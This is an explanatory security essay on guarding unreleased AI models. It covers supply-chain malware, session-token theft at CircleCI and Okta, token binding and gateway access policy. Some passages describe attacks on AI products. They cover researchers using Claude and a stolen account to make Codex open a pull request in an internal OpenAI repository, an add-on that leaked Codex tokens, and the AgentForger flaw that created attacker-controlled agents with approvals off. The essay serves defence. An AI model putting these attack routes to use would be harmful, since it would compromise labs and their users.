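In May 2026 malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers through TanStack, a widely used open-source software library. Attackers had planted malicious code in packages that developers download, as part of a broader campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. The company's own account, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), reports that the attackers tried to steal credentials from a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could access, and took "limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, or that anyone had misused the credentials. The account doesn't mention unreleased models.

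The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced them and required Mac users to update. It also isolated the affected machines and accounts, ended user sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun rolling out new controls, including a setting called minimumReleaseAge, which makes the package manager refuse software published too recently. Malicious packages are often discovered within hours or days, so a short wait avoids many of them. But OpenAI was rolling out the controls in phases, and the two computers didn't yet have the configuration that would have blocked the download.

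Partial coverage protects a company less than the percentage suggests. Suppose a protection is on 90% of laptops, and 20 laptops chosen at random encounter a malicious package. The chance that at least one of them is unprotected is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

At 95% coverage the chance is still 64%, and at 99% it is 18%. To get it below 5%, the lab would need the protection on about 99.74% of laptops, or all but roughly one in 390. OpenAI hasn't published its coverage or the number of machines exposed, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than estimate OpenAI's risk.

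Real exposures aren't random either, and the order of the rollout can matter more than the percentage of laptops protected. Suppose developers make up a fifth of the staff and are the only people who install packages. If the lab protects them first, then at 90% coverage the unprotected laptops all belong to people who aren't exposed to the malware. If it protects them last, perhaps because their computers are the hardest to standardise, half the developers are still unprotected at that point, and 20 exposures will almost certainly infect at least one of them.

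A lab can also require the new setting for the High tier. Laptops without it would lose access to unreleased models until they had it, which would give their users a reason to accept the update quickly. A laptop without the setting could still be infected, but it couldn't reach the models. Early in a rollout, the rule would lock out most of the staff, so it becomes practical only once the great majority of the people who use those models have the setting.

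### The attacker's computer and the infected laptop

Device checks work best against an attacker who has stolen credentials and tries them from another computer. They would have stopped the people who phished Twilio's employees, even with a correct password and a fresh code, because the attackers' machine had no device certificate. If the identity provider checks the device before it asks for any other proof, the attacker can't trigger an approval prompt, which also prevents MFA fatigue attacks. The same check would stop a contractor's friends from using a shared password at home. However, the gate has to check the device on every request. If it checks only at sign-in, it will accept a stolen session token from anywhere unless the token is tied to a device key.

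Malware on an approved computer is much harder to stop. As in the Okta breach, the requests come from a computer that the gate accepts. The private key never leaves the chip, but the malware doesn't need to take it, because the laptop signs the connection as usual. Posture checks reduce infections by keeping machines patched, and may reveal one if the security software detects it. If the malware goes undetected, as new malware often does at first, the laptop stays in the High tier.

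The tier system also helps the security team respond once it notices a problem. Google's incident responders can remove trust from any machine that behaves maliciously, and the gateways then refuse it within seconds or minutes. King and colleagues recommend sending logs to a central system and designing laptops to report abnormal behaviour before advanced malware can disable their logging.

Labs have particular difficulty here because the developers who use unreleased models most heavily for coding also install the most outside software. A lab could have them install and run packages on a separate remote machine that holds no employee's session or device key. Malware in a package would then start on a machine that the gateway rejects, and would still have to get from there to the developer's laptop, which the gateway accepts.

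## Making a stolen session useless

A thief who copies a session token can bypass even a hardware security key. Suppose an evaluator signs in with her key at 9 a.m. and gets a 12-hour token. If a thief copies the token at 10 a.m. and the gateway doesn't check the device, the thief can query the same models until 9 p.m. The gateway won't require the key again, because a valid token means someone has already signed in. The evaluator's own session keeps working, so she has no reason to suspect a theft.

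Changing her password may not help either, since some services keep existing sessions open after a password change. Protection has to come from the token or from what the gateway checks alongside it.

### Malware at CircleCI

Malware on the employee's computer is the most direct way to get a token. Browsers store session cookies so that people stay signed in after a restart, and an infostealer can copy all of them in seconds. Coding tools also store tokens. In June 2026, the security news site The Hacker News reported that codexui-android, a working add-on for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with more than 29,000 downloads a week, had been sending its users' Codex tokens to an attacker for a month.

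CircleCI, which builds and tests code for other software companies, published a detailed account of such a theft in January 2023. Malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the antivirus software missed it. The malware stole the cookie for a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with two-factor authentication. The attacker used the cookie from another location to impersonate the engineer, whose job included generating access tokens for production systems.

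The attacker explored CircleCI's systems on 19 December and took data on 22 December, including keys and tokens that customers had stored with the company. The data was encrypted, but the attacker extracted the encryption keys from a running process. CircleCI began investigating only after a customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December, and on 4 January it told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it.

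If the cookie had worked only with a private key in the laptop's security chip, the attacker couldn't have used it from another machine. A hardware key for sign-in would not have helped. CircleCI later added step-up checks for employees with production access to stop someone who holds a stolen session.

A browser flaw can also expose tokens without any malware. In *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, Pedhapati and sudi describe a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser that let them capture OAuth tokens for any site. OAuth is a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without knowing the password. Relay phishing can also capture a token during sign-in if the lab still accepts a sign-in method that a fake page can relay.

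### Troubleshooting files at Okta

In the autumn of 2023, attackers obtained session tokens from files that customers had sent to Okta's support team. When a web page isn't working properly, support staff often ask for a HAR file, a recording of everything the browser sent and received. The recording includes the user's session cookies unless someone removes them first.

According to Okta, an intruder had access to files in its support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The files belonged to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of Okta's customers, and the intruder used tokens in the files to take over sessions at five of them. The intruder got in with a service account, which is an account meant for software. An employee's personal Google account contained the password, probably because the employee had signed in to that Google account in Chrome on a work laptop. Okta concluded that an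 attacker had most likely compromised the employee's Google account or a personal device.

Cloudflare was one of the five. Its hardware keys had kept out phishers in 2022, but this time the attackers used a token from an employee's support ticket to get into Cloudflare's Okta system without a key. Cloudflare noticed and contained the intrusion before Okta warned it.

The identity security company BeyondTrust, another of the five, reported that the attackers used an administrator's cookie within 30 minutes of the administrator uploading the file. BeyondTrust's policy blocked them from the administration page because their computer wasn't a managed device. They then sent the same cookie to Okta's API, which didn't apply the same check, and created a new account. BeyondTrust disabled the account. A lab's chat page and API can differ in the same way, so the gateway has to apply the same session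 and device checks to both.

Okta's customer 1Password, a password manager company, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and another customer, BeyondTrust, did so on 2 October. Okta didn't find the intruder's downloads in its logs until 13 October, when BeyondTrust gave it a suspicious IP address. Okta later offered a feature that makes administrators sign in again when their network changes. This would stop many thieves who use a copied token from another country, but not one who can route traffic through the employee's own network.

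The simplest remedy is to remove the tokens from the file. Cloudflare published a tool for this after the breach, and Chrome now leaves cookies out of exported recordings by default. A lab should also end the employee's session after any recording leaves the company, in case the clean-up missed a token.

### From OpenAI's help forum to its code

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron reached an internal OpenAI code repository through OpenAI's public help forum. They were doing security research and did no damage. The case matters here because some employees had simply signed in to the forum, and none had made a mistake that training could have prevented.

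The forum runs on Discourse, an open-source discussion program. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, explains that the researchers took control of the forum's server through a flaw in how it processed uploaded images. They then used a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on system to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum.

Some of those people worked at OpenAI. One employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's organisation on GitHub, where developers store and review code. The researchers told Codex to open a harmless pull request, a proposed change to the code, in an internal repository. This proved they had access to the repository, and they deliberately avoided looking at sensitive information.

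The team began on 23 July and took control of the forum on the morning of 25 July, according to Trent (2026) in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. Hacktron wrote that getting from discovery to the repository took "less than 72 hours", in a post quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side about 14 hours after receiving the report.

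The June date that Deutscher (2026) gives for these events in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* is almost certainly a mistake. The researchers used Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, and OpenAI posted a notice that its forum was back on 27 July.

Published reports also differ on how many accounts the researchers took over. The Hacker News reports that they took over several employees' accounts, whereas Bradbury and CBS News mention one. The flaw may have given access to several accounts, although the demonstration needed only one.

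OpenAI has published little about the case. By 19 September it had not publicly described the login flaw, according to The Hacker News. On 1 September it paid a $6,500 bounty, which it said was for its own flaw and not for the researchers' actions against Discourse, because its bounty program didn't allow testing of the forum. OpenAI is also partnering with Hacktron to look for vulnerabilities, according to a notice above Pedhapati and sudi's post.

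None of the published reports mentions unreleased models, but Deutscher writes that the sign-on system behind employees' forum accounts also controls their access to sensitive internal systems. If so, an internal chat page that relied on that system could have been exposed in the same way, unless it made its own further checks.

The attack on the forum was also cheap. Hacktron found the same family of image flaws at several other companies, and Trent puts the cost of the AI model's work across the whole campaign at under $3,000. Hacktron says only the online shopping company Shopify noticed the attempts. An earlier Claude model had found the flaw but couldn't exploit it reliably, and Opus 5 produced a working attack overnight. A lab should therefore expect someone to break into one of its less important services, and make sure that nothing the attacker gets there works at the gateway.

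### Limiting a token to one service

Hacktron stressed that the fault that let the attack move from the forum to employees' accounts was in OpenAI's sign-on system, not in Discourse. Trent points out that an attacker who controlled any other service on the same sign-in path could have done the same. Whatever the exact mechanism was, sign-in credentials from the forum could be turned into sessions at ChatGPT and Codex. To prevent this, a token issued for one service must not work at another.

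The usual way to enforce this is an audience limit. When an identity provider signs a token, it includes the audience, which is the service the token is for. The gateway should make these checks before it accepts one:

1. The signature belongs to the lab's own identity provider.
2. The audience is this gateway.
3. The token is the right type. A statement that someone has signed in, for example, is not permission to query a model.
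4. The token has not expired.

If developers leave out the second check, the system still appears to work because the gateway admits legitimate users. But it also admits anyone with a valid token for another service, such as the canteen menu. The lab should test for this by sending the gateway valid tokens for other services and confirming that it refuses every one.

Common sign-in standards have included audience limits for years, so a lab doesn't need a new product to use them. They don't protect against someone who copies a token meant for the gateway, or who copies the identity provider's session cookie, which lets the user get tokens for other services. If a service can exchange one token for another, the exchange also needs an audience check, or an attacker can trade a forum token for a gateway token.

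A forum also needs only a user's identity from the identity provider, and has no reason to hold anything that gives access to that user's other accounts. Trent goes further and recommends keeping community sign-in entirely separate from production sign-in. The few employees who post on the forum would need a second account, which is a small inconvenience, but the separation protects the lab even if someone forgets an audience check.

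The employee's Codex account gave access to more than Codex. Hacktron warned that such accounts may also be connected to Slack, Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive, according to 李's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*. An attacker with the session can use those connections without stealing a separate token for each service. Labs should therefore not connect these services to any account that employees use on public-facing sites.

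### How much a shorter session saves

A token that expires soon is worth less to a thief. The saving is easy to estimate if the thief keeps one answer running at a time and the model produces 50 output tokens a second. (An output token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and has nothing to do with a session token.) If the theft happens at a random moment in a session of *L* seconds, the thief has *L*/2 seconds left on average, and the expected haul is:

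50 × *L*/2 output tokens

A thief who steals a 12-hour session halfway through has six hours to use it. At 50 output tokens per second, that is enough for 1.08 million tokens, or around 800,000 English words. With a 15-minute session, the thief has 7.5 minutes, enough for 22,500 tokens, or about 17,000 words. The shorter session cuts the loss by a factor of 48.

The estimate depends on when in the session the theft happens. A relay phisher captures the session token at the start and gets the full 15 minutes, which doubles the yield to 45,000 output tokens. The thief can also run requests in parallel. With 20 at once, an average theft from a 15-minute session yields 450,000 output tokens, so a short session lifetime also needs a cap on parallel requests.

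Even 22,500 output tokens would show an outsider that the model exists and roughly how good it is. Short sessions protect better against a competitor who wants millions of answers for distillation.

Short-lived tokens also work best when the thief is slow to use them. At BeyondTrust, the attackers used the cookie up to half an hour after the upload, when a 15-minute token might well have expired. But automated theft involves no such delay. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), researchers found a flaw in Codex that could have exposed GitHub tokens even though these were short-lived. A short lifetime does little to stop an attacker who can use a token at once, or steal a new one whenever the old one expires.

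The lab also has to check how sessions renew. Many systems pair a short-lived access token with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens without making the user sign in again. Suppose the access token lasts 15 minutes and the refresh token 30 days. Someone who steals an unbound refresh token at a random moment has 15 days left on average, enough to generate 64.8 million output tokens from one stream. That is 60 times the loss from the 12-hour session the lab was trying to improve on.

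Some services issue a new refresh token at every use and cancel the old one. If the old token arrives again, two parties have copies, so the service ends the session. This catches many thieves, but only once both parties have tried to renew. If a thief renews on Friday evening and the employee doesn't open the laptop until Monday, the thief can use the session all weekend.

The identity provider's cookie causes the same problem in browsers. A chat page may end its own session after 15 minutes and then send the browser back to the identity provider, which silently opens a new one because its cookie is still valid. Anyone who has stolen that cookie, the kind CircleCI's attacker had, gets the new session too.

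Many web services extend a session whenever the user does something. A thief can keep such a session open indefinitely by sending a prompt every few minutes, so the lab needs a fixed limit, such as one working day, as well as the shorter inactivity limit.

Asking employees to touch a security key at every renewal would solve much of this, but at 15-minute intervals it would mean 32 touches in an eight-hour day, and people would stop thinking about what they were approving. Silent renewal is better, provided the laptop has to use a private key that a thief can't copy.

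### Ending a session before it expires

Sometimes the lab learns of a theft while the token is still valid. If it ends the session 30 minutes after the theft, the thief can get at most 90,000 output tokens from a single stream, even if the session would have lasted all day. But the gateway has to cut off access as soon as the lab ends the session, and many services don't do this immediately.

Services commonly check signed tokens without contacting the identity provider because this is faster. But a token's signature stays valid after the lab disables the employee's account. Unless the service has another way to detect the change, it accepts the token until it expires.

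A lab can keep a central list of open sessions for its own gateway, which checks that a prompt's session is on the list before forwarding the prompt. The check takes a few milliseconds, which nobody will notice when the answer takes several seconds or more. When a session ends, the gateway should also stop any answers still running, since an agent's task can otherwise continue for hours.

Services run by different companies can't easily share such a list, but they can send one another revocation signals. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, approved final versions of its Shared Signals Framework and a companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, in September 2025. They work roughly like this:

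1. The security software on a laptop detects malware and alerts the identity provider.
2. The identity provider ends the employee's sessions.
3. It sends a signed message to every service that has subscribed, with the user and the reason.
4. Each service checks the signature and closes its own session for that user.

Microsoft has built a similar system into its business products and warns that a signal can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Support varies among other suppliers, and a service that never subscribed won't receive signals. A lab should ask each supplier which signals its product sends and which it acts on, because some products do only one.

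Signals don't help until someone knows about the theft. CircleCI's attacker had finished a week before the customer's report. Even a company that knows about a theft can miss some of the stolen credentials. After the Okta breach, Cloudflare replaced thousands of exposed credentials but missed one access token and three service accounts because it believed they were unused. In November 2023, attackers used them to reach its internal wiki, its bug tracker and some of its source code.

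### Binding the token to a key

A lab can bind tokens in three ways, which differ in how often the device proves it has the private key and what software each way needs.

With certificate-bound tokens, the laptop gives the proof whenever it opens an encrypted connection:

1. The laptop connects with its device certificate and signs part of the connection set-up with the matching private key.
2. The server that issues the token puts a hash of the certificate into it.
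3. On each later request, the gateway compares that hash with the certificate on the current connection and refuses the request if they differ.

This method has been an internet standard since 2020 and suits a lab whose laptops already have device certificates. A thief who phishes or copies the token can't open a matching connection. In large systems, though, a separate component often handles the encrypted connection, and it has to forward the certificate's details with the request in a way that outsiders can't forge. A token also stops working when the laptop renews its certificate, so the employee's software has to request a new token.

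DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts the proof in the request itself. It became a standard in 2023 and works even where certificates are awkward, for example in a command-line program:

1. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private one. The server puts a hash of the public key into the token.
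3. For every request, the program signs a short proof that contains the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The gateway checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the token, and rejects any proof that is old or that it has seen before.

If an attacker finds a DPoP-bound token in a log or a support file, the proof next to it has almost certainly expired. The protection depends on how the private key is stored, because a program that keeps the key in an ordinary file beside the token can lose both to the same malware. An attacker who briefly controls the computer could also sign proofs for later use. The gateway can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh random value that the gateway issued.

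Several large identity providers support DPoP, but every program and service on the path must support it too. If a gateway still accepts ordinary bearer tokens from older programs, an attacker can use a stolen one to bypass DPoP.

Device Bound Session Credentials, or DBSC, bring the same idea to ordinary web pages. Google designed the system and made it generally available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026, with Macs to follow. The website has to add support, but employees don't have to do anything:

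1. After sign-in, the website asks the browser to start a bound session.
2. The browser creates a key pair, with the private key in the laptop's security chip, and sends the public key to the website.
3. The website sets a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, the website sends a challenge, the browser signs it, and the website issues a new cookie.

The cookie is still a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires, but can't renew it. If it lasts ten minutes, a thief who copies it at a random moment has five minutes on average, enough to collect 15,000 output tokens from one stream. A cookie from a HAR file would normally have expired before anyone opened the file.

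DBSC doesn't protect a session if an attacker is present at sign-in. If an employee signs in through a relay page, the website starts the session with the attacker's browser and binds the session to the attacker's key. Malware already on the laptop may also be able to register its own key. Phishing-resistant sign-in counters the relay page. To counter the malware, the lab can require the device certificate it issued when it set up the laptop, before the infection.

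A lab can't assume that every browser supports DBSC, and even Chrome can't use it on a computer without a suitable chip. A public website can sensibly fall back to an ordinary cookie, because otherwise it would lock customers out. For unreleased models, the gateway should refuse any session without DBSC, and the lab should give staff a browser and laptop that support it.

| Defence | Availability in late 2026 | What remains possible |
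|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | A setting in most sign-in systems | Immediate use, and renewal with a stolen refresh token or sign-on cookie |
| Revocation signals | Final standards since September 2025, with uneven product support | Any use before somebody detects the theft |
| Audience limit | Part of long-established standards | Use at the service the token was meant for |
| Certificate-bound token | Standard since 2020, practical on managed devices | Use from the infected laptop itself |
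| DPoP | Standard since 2023, mostly for apps and APIs | Use from the infected laptop, or anywhere if the key sits in a file |
| DBSC | Chrome on Windows since April 2026, other platforms vary | A few minutes' use of a copied cookie, or longer use from the infected laptop |

For an internal chat page, a lab with managed laptops should start with audience limits and certificate-bound sessions, because neither requires waiting for browser makers to add support. A 15-minute token with silent renewal limits the damage if the binding fails. DPoP is the better choice for command-line tools. DBSC is most useful for the identity provider's own cookie and for outside services that a lab can't put behind its certificates.

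OpenAI offers its users an opt-in setting, Advanced Account Security, that turns off passwords and reduces "exposure from compromised sessions" for both ChatGPT and Codex. Covering both products makes sense because Hacktron's researchers got into both through one flaw.

### When the attacker uses the key in place

Bound tokens have the same weakness as device certificates: malware can send prompts from the employee's own laptop, and the security chip signs for them as usual. An attacker can sometimes misuse the employee's session without infecting the laptop. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported on AgentForger, a flaw that the security company Zenity Labs had found in ChatGPT's workspace agents. If a signed-in employee clicked a malicious link, the employee's browser could create an AI agent that the attacker controlled, with the employee's access and with approvals switched off. OpenAI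 had fixed the flaw by 8 June. Binding the token wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the employee's own browser automatically attached the session to the request. Websites can defend against this by checking that a request started on their own pages and asking for confirmation before creating anything with lasting access.

Binding still helps against malware. An intruder who copies a bearer token can leave the laptop within seconds and use the token from elsewhere all night. If the token is bound, the intruder has to keep a connection to the laptop open while running queries, which gives the security software more time to detect the intrusion, and access stops when the employee closes the lid. One stream could still produce 1.44 million output tokens during an eight-hour day, more than the average loss from a stolen 12-hour bearer session, so a lab that binds its tokens still needs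 to limit usage per session.

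## Deciding each request at the gateway

A signed-in employee on a healthy laptop may still have no reason to use a particular model. The gateway therefore needs an access rule for each unreleased model. It has to apply that rule to every prompt, because an employee can change projects, lose a laptop or leave the company within hours of signing in.

Google has described a gateway of this kind in unusual detail. The work began after Operation Aurora, a 2009 attack on the company, according to the BeyondCorp project's website, and the first paper followed in 2014. Osborn and colleagues explain that the first version copied the rules of the old network perimeter, and that Google gradually replaced them as it learned more about its devices. Google tested the proposed rules against records of real network traffic to find out what would break, and also found services still running that had supposedly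 been shut down. A lab should look for such services too, because a forgotten test server that still answers prompts is a way around the gateway.

### How Google's Access Proxy handles a request

Google could have made every internal application check users and devices for itself. Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, explain that this would have slowed down every launch and every change. Google instead put the checks in one component, the Access Proxy, and required all internal web applications to move behind it. A request goes through five steps:

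1. The request arrives with the user's credential and the address of an application. The laptop has already proved, when it opened the connection, that it holds the private key for its device certificate.
2. The proxy identifies the user through Google's identity provider and the laptop through its certificate.
3. The proxy asks a central service, the Access Control Engine, for a yes or a no. The engine looks up the rules for that application, the user's groups and the device's trust tier.
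4. If the answer is yes, the proxy removes the user's credential, adds facts of its own such as the device's tier, and forwards the request over an encrypted connection on which both ends prove their identity.
5. The proxy logs the user, the device, the response code and enough detail to reconstruct the decision later.

Removing the credential in step 4 protects the other applications. If an attacker controls a minor internal tool, the requests it receives contain no credential that the attacker could present at the proxy to reach a more sensitive application.

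The engine checks its rules in order and applies the first one that matches the request. Global rules come first, such as one that bars devices in a low tier from submitting source code. Rules for single applications follow, such as one that admits a particular group of vendors. When Google revokes someone's access, it adds the person to a special group, which one of the first global rules denies all access.

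One rule near the top can also protect the whole company in an emergency. When plug-ins shipped with Chrome had an exploitable flaw, Google wrote a rule that sent outdated browsers to a page with update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

The proxy applies broad rules, and the application behind it decides finer questions, such as whether a particular user may edit a particular record. Cittadini and colleagues found that the two sets of rules overlap very little.

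### Where Google ran into trouble

The rules multiplied as more applications moved behind the proxy, and one team couldn't maintain them all. Google let each application's owners write their own rules, while the proxy team tested the changes and released them gradually. Some logic errors still reached production, so engineers need a quick way to undo a change that locks people out or gives access to too many.

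Employees also wanted to know why the proxy had refused them, and the reason became less obvious as Google added exceptions. Osborn and colleagues describe a service that traces how a device got its current tier and suggests a fix. When the proxy dropped connections from laptops without a valid certificate, the browser displayed an obscure error, so Google accepted those connections and showed a proper refusal page.

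Google also had trouble with programs other than browsers. Some third-party software couldn't present a certificate, and Google had to write its own replacement for cURL, a common command-line tool for sending web requests. Labs should expect similar problems, since researchers often query models from the command line.

Google's rules depend on the address in a request, so they don't suit requests that differ only in the body of the message. Cittadini and colleagues mention this limitation only briefly, but it matters more for AI models. Prompts for different models often go to the same address, with the model's name in a field inside the message, so a rule based on addresses can't distinguish a public model from an unreleased one.

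The lab can give each unreleased model its own address, or have the gateway read the model's name from the request. If the gateway reads the name, it should also rewrite the request, keeping only the name it checked, before forwarding it. Otherwise an attacker could name two models in one request, and the gateway might check the first while the model server uses the second.

### The same parts in NIST's terms

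Product descriptions usually follow the vocabulary of Rose and colleagues, whose NIST guide divides the gate into a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. The decision point has two parts, an engine that decides and an administrator that carries out the decision. Google's components fit the scheme roughly:

| NIST's term | What it does | At Google | In front of a lab's models |
|---|---|---|---|
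| Policy engine | Decides yes or no | Access Control Engine | A rules service that the gateway asks |
| Policy administrator | Opens, pauses and closes sessions | Part of the proxy's work | The gateway's session manager |
| Policy enforcement point | Passes or blocks the traffic | Access Proxy | Inference gateway |
| Data sources | Supply the facts | Device inventory, identity provider | The same, plus a list of who may use which model |

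NIST allows one product to do all of this, but splitting the work lets the engine run on a separate machine that never handles prompts, so fewer people and programs need access to it. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can edit the engine's rules can grant access to anything, by mistake or on purpose, so they want every change logged. A lab should require a second person to approve any change that widens access to an unreleased model. The lab should also limit who can read the rules, because a reader could learn which accounts are worth stealing.

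An engine can decide by criteria, allowing a request only if it meets every condition, or by score, adding up weighted evidence and allowing the request if the total is high enough. A score is suitable for judging whether a sign-in looks unusual, but it's a poor basis for permission, because a secure laptop and a familiar location could make up for the person not being assigned to the model.

An engine can also judge each request alone or consider recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An engine that judges each request alone would approve all of them.

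### A policy for one model

Suppose a lab has an unreleased model called Heron. Its policy could be this short:

1. **Refuse** if the account is suspended, the session has ended or the laptop is reported lost.
2. **Refuse** if the person has already received 300,000 output tokens from Heron today.
3. **Allow** if all four conditions hold: the person is in the group `heron-evaluators`, the laptop is in the High tier and assigned to that person, the stated purpose matches one of the person's current Heron projects, and the person has touched a security key in the past four hours.
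4. **Ask for a key touch** if the first three conditions in rule 3 hold.
5. **Refuse** everything else.

As at Google, the gateway applies the first rule that matches, so the order matters. If someone moved rule 4 above rule 3, evaluators would have to touch their keys for every prompt. Rule 5 makes refusal the default, so if a fault leaves the group list empty, nobody gets in.

Three people send Heron a prompt on the same day:

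| | Alice, 10:40 | Bob, 14:20 | Carol, 11:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | `heron-evaluators` | `heron-evaluators` | Evaluators of another model |
| Laptop | High tier, her own | High tier, his own | High tier, her own |
| Purpose | Coding tests, her current project | Coding tests, his current project | Coding tests, but no Heron project |
| Last key touch | 9:05 | 9:05 | 11:10 |
| Output tokens from Heron today | 42,000 | 110,000 | 0 |
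| Deciding rule | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Result | Allowed | Step-up check | Refused |

After Bob touches his key, the gateway runs his request through the policy again from rule 1, in case something else has changed in the meantime. Rule 3 now allows it. Touching her key wouldn't help Carol, because a step-up check confirms who she is but doesn't give her the permission she lacks.

The limit in rule 2 equals 100 minutes of continuous output at 50 tokens a second. It has to apply to each person across all sessions and devices, or a thief could get a fresh allowance by opening a new session. The gateway should also cut off a reply if it reaches the limit partway through.

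The purpose condition gives limited protection against an intruder at Alice's laptop, who can also pick "coding tests" from the menu. The gateway can't tell whether the prompt has that purpose. But the condition does end access when a project ends, and it gives the security team a stated purpose to compare with the prompts if they investigate.

Under the four-hour limit, an intruder who takes over a laptop straight after a touch has four hours before the next one is required. A one-hour limit would shorten that but would require eight touches in a working day instead of two. The lab can keep the longer limit for ordinary prompts and ask for a separate touch before riskier actions, such as starting a large batch of prompts or giving the model access to tools. A security key has no screen, so the page should show what the touch will approve. The gateway should accept the touch only for that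 action.

### Refusals that don't reveal a model

When the gateway refuses Carol's request, it should give the same response as it would for a model that doesn't exist. If it replied that she lacked permission for Heron, she would know that Heron exists, and an outsider with her session could test a list of likely names to see which were real. The menu on the chat page should also show each person only the models they may use.

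People mention models in meetings, code and screenshots, so the lab should assume that an attacker already knows a model's name. Hiding names therefore can't replace the policy.

Vague refusals would frustrate people who have permission. The gateway can show anyone in `heron-evaluators` the real reason, such as a laptop that needs an update, because they already know about the model.

### Cached decisions

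A lab's gateway rarely needs to save time by storing a decision and reusing it for the next few minutes. If 2,000 employees each send 200 prompts a day, the gateway handles 400,000 requests, or about 14 a second over eight hours, which a modest rules service can manage.

If the lab stores decisions, a revoked user can continue until the stored decision expires. With a five-minute cache, a thief could get up to 15,000 more output tokens from a single stream. Each stored decision must also apply only to the person, laptop, session and model it was made for. If the engineers leave out the model, approval for a public model will also grant access to Heron.

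Google caches facts instead. It works out each device's tier in advance and sends it to the gateways, which combine it with current information when a request arrives. Osborn and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the delay in spreading changes to the gateways caused no trouble. They were more concerned about facts that nobody can compute in advance, such as whether the user has just completed a second sign-in step.

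### Long replies after access ends

A decision at the start of a request can't cover everything that follows. Google Cloud's *Managing IAP sessions* warns of this limit in its Identity-Aware Proxy, which puts similar checks in front of customers' applications. The proxy checks a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, only when it opens. Data can then flow without another check.

Many chat pages use a connection of this kind to display a reply as the model generates it. If the lab suspends an account at the start of a ten-minute reply, the user can still receive 30,000 output tokens, or could receive 540,000 if the request is a three-hour agent task. If the page keeps one connection open all day and sends every prompt through it, a check made only when the connection opens covers just the first prompt.

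The gateway should therefore make a new decision for each prompt, whatever connection it uses. It should also keep a list of replies in progress so that it can signal the model servers to stop when the lab ends a session. As a safeguard against lost messages, it can repeat the check every 30 seconds during a reply, which limits the loss to 1,500 output tokens per stream. The repeated check should ignore the age of the last key touch, so that Bob's reply doesn't break off when his four hours run out.

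A finished reply may also be stored in the conversation history or a results folder. Opening it later needs permission too, or a suspended user could still read it.

### When the policy engine is down

If the engine doesn't respond, the gateway can fail open and allow requests, or fail closed and refuse them. An engine that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A gateway that fails open leaves the models unprotected during that time, and an attacker who can crash the engine can choose when an outage begins.

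Failing closed is the only sensible choice for unreleased models, but a fault in one service can then stop hundreds of people working. Rose and colleagues suggest running copies of the engine in several places. Google's proxy also keeps local copies of the data it needs, according to Cittadini and colleagues. During an outage, a lab could let the gateway decide from a local copy of the rules and permissions for 15 minutes, then have it refuse all requests. Someone the lab dismisses during those minutes might keep access, so the security team also needs a way to block an account directly at the gateway.

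The people who repair the gateway need to reach their tools without going through it. Google built repair routes that don't run through the proxy, and a very small group of maintainers can replay a log of inventory changes to restore the last good state. At a lab, such a route should reach only the gateway's configuration, because a route that also reached the model servers would let someone bypass the gateway's checks.

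### Model servers that refuse everyone else

The gateway's policy doesn't apply to requests that reach the model servers without passing through the gateway. Firewalls should block these requests, but people misconfigure them. Google Cloud's *Securing your app with signed headers* tells customers to have the proxy sign each request and the application check the signature. The check still works if someone accidentally switches off the proxy, misconfigures the firewall or connects from inside the same cloud project.

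For a lab, it's safer if the policy engine signs and the gateway only carries the result:

1. The engine allows a request and signs a short statement with the person, the model, a hash of the message and an expiry time 30 seconds away.
2. The gateway forwards the message with the statement.
3. The model server checks the signature, the model's name, the hash and the time, and refuses any statement it has seen before.

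An intruder who controls the gateway can still read the traffic that passes through it, which is serious, but can't forge permission for a new prompt because the signing key is on another machine. The encrypted connection between gateway and server should require both ends to prove their identity, so that a stolen statement can't be used elsewhere.

Automatic health checks complicate this because they arrive without a signature. A server can answer them at a separate address that reports only whether the server is running. If engineers instead exempt the whole server from the signature requirement to stop the error messages, they remove the protection.

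### Google's Beyond Zero proposal

Google now considers its BeyondCorp access model too coarse. Valente and Zalewski (2026) argue in *Beyond Zero* that BeyondCorp was designed for people working at human speed, and that it placed trust in whole applications. An AI agent can read far more than a person in the same time, and often has all of its user's permissions, including ones the user never needed.

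Beyond Zero decides whether to allow each action on each resource, for both people and agents. Every request must meet a set of fixed rules. An AI system also assesses whether the action makes sense, given the person's job, current assignments and recent activity, and the sensitivity of the data. Much of this work has to happen in advance, since an access decision can't wait for lengthy reasoning. A fast check uses the prepared facts, and a slower investigation looks at a longer period of activity.

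The system can allow an action, refuse it or issue a challenge. A challenge might require the person to give a reason, touch a security key, get a manager's approval or take a selfie. If the risk is higher, the system can impose a containment, which withdraws some or all of the person's access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but others last until the security team has spoken to the person.

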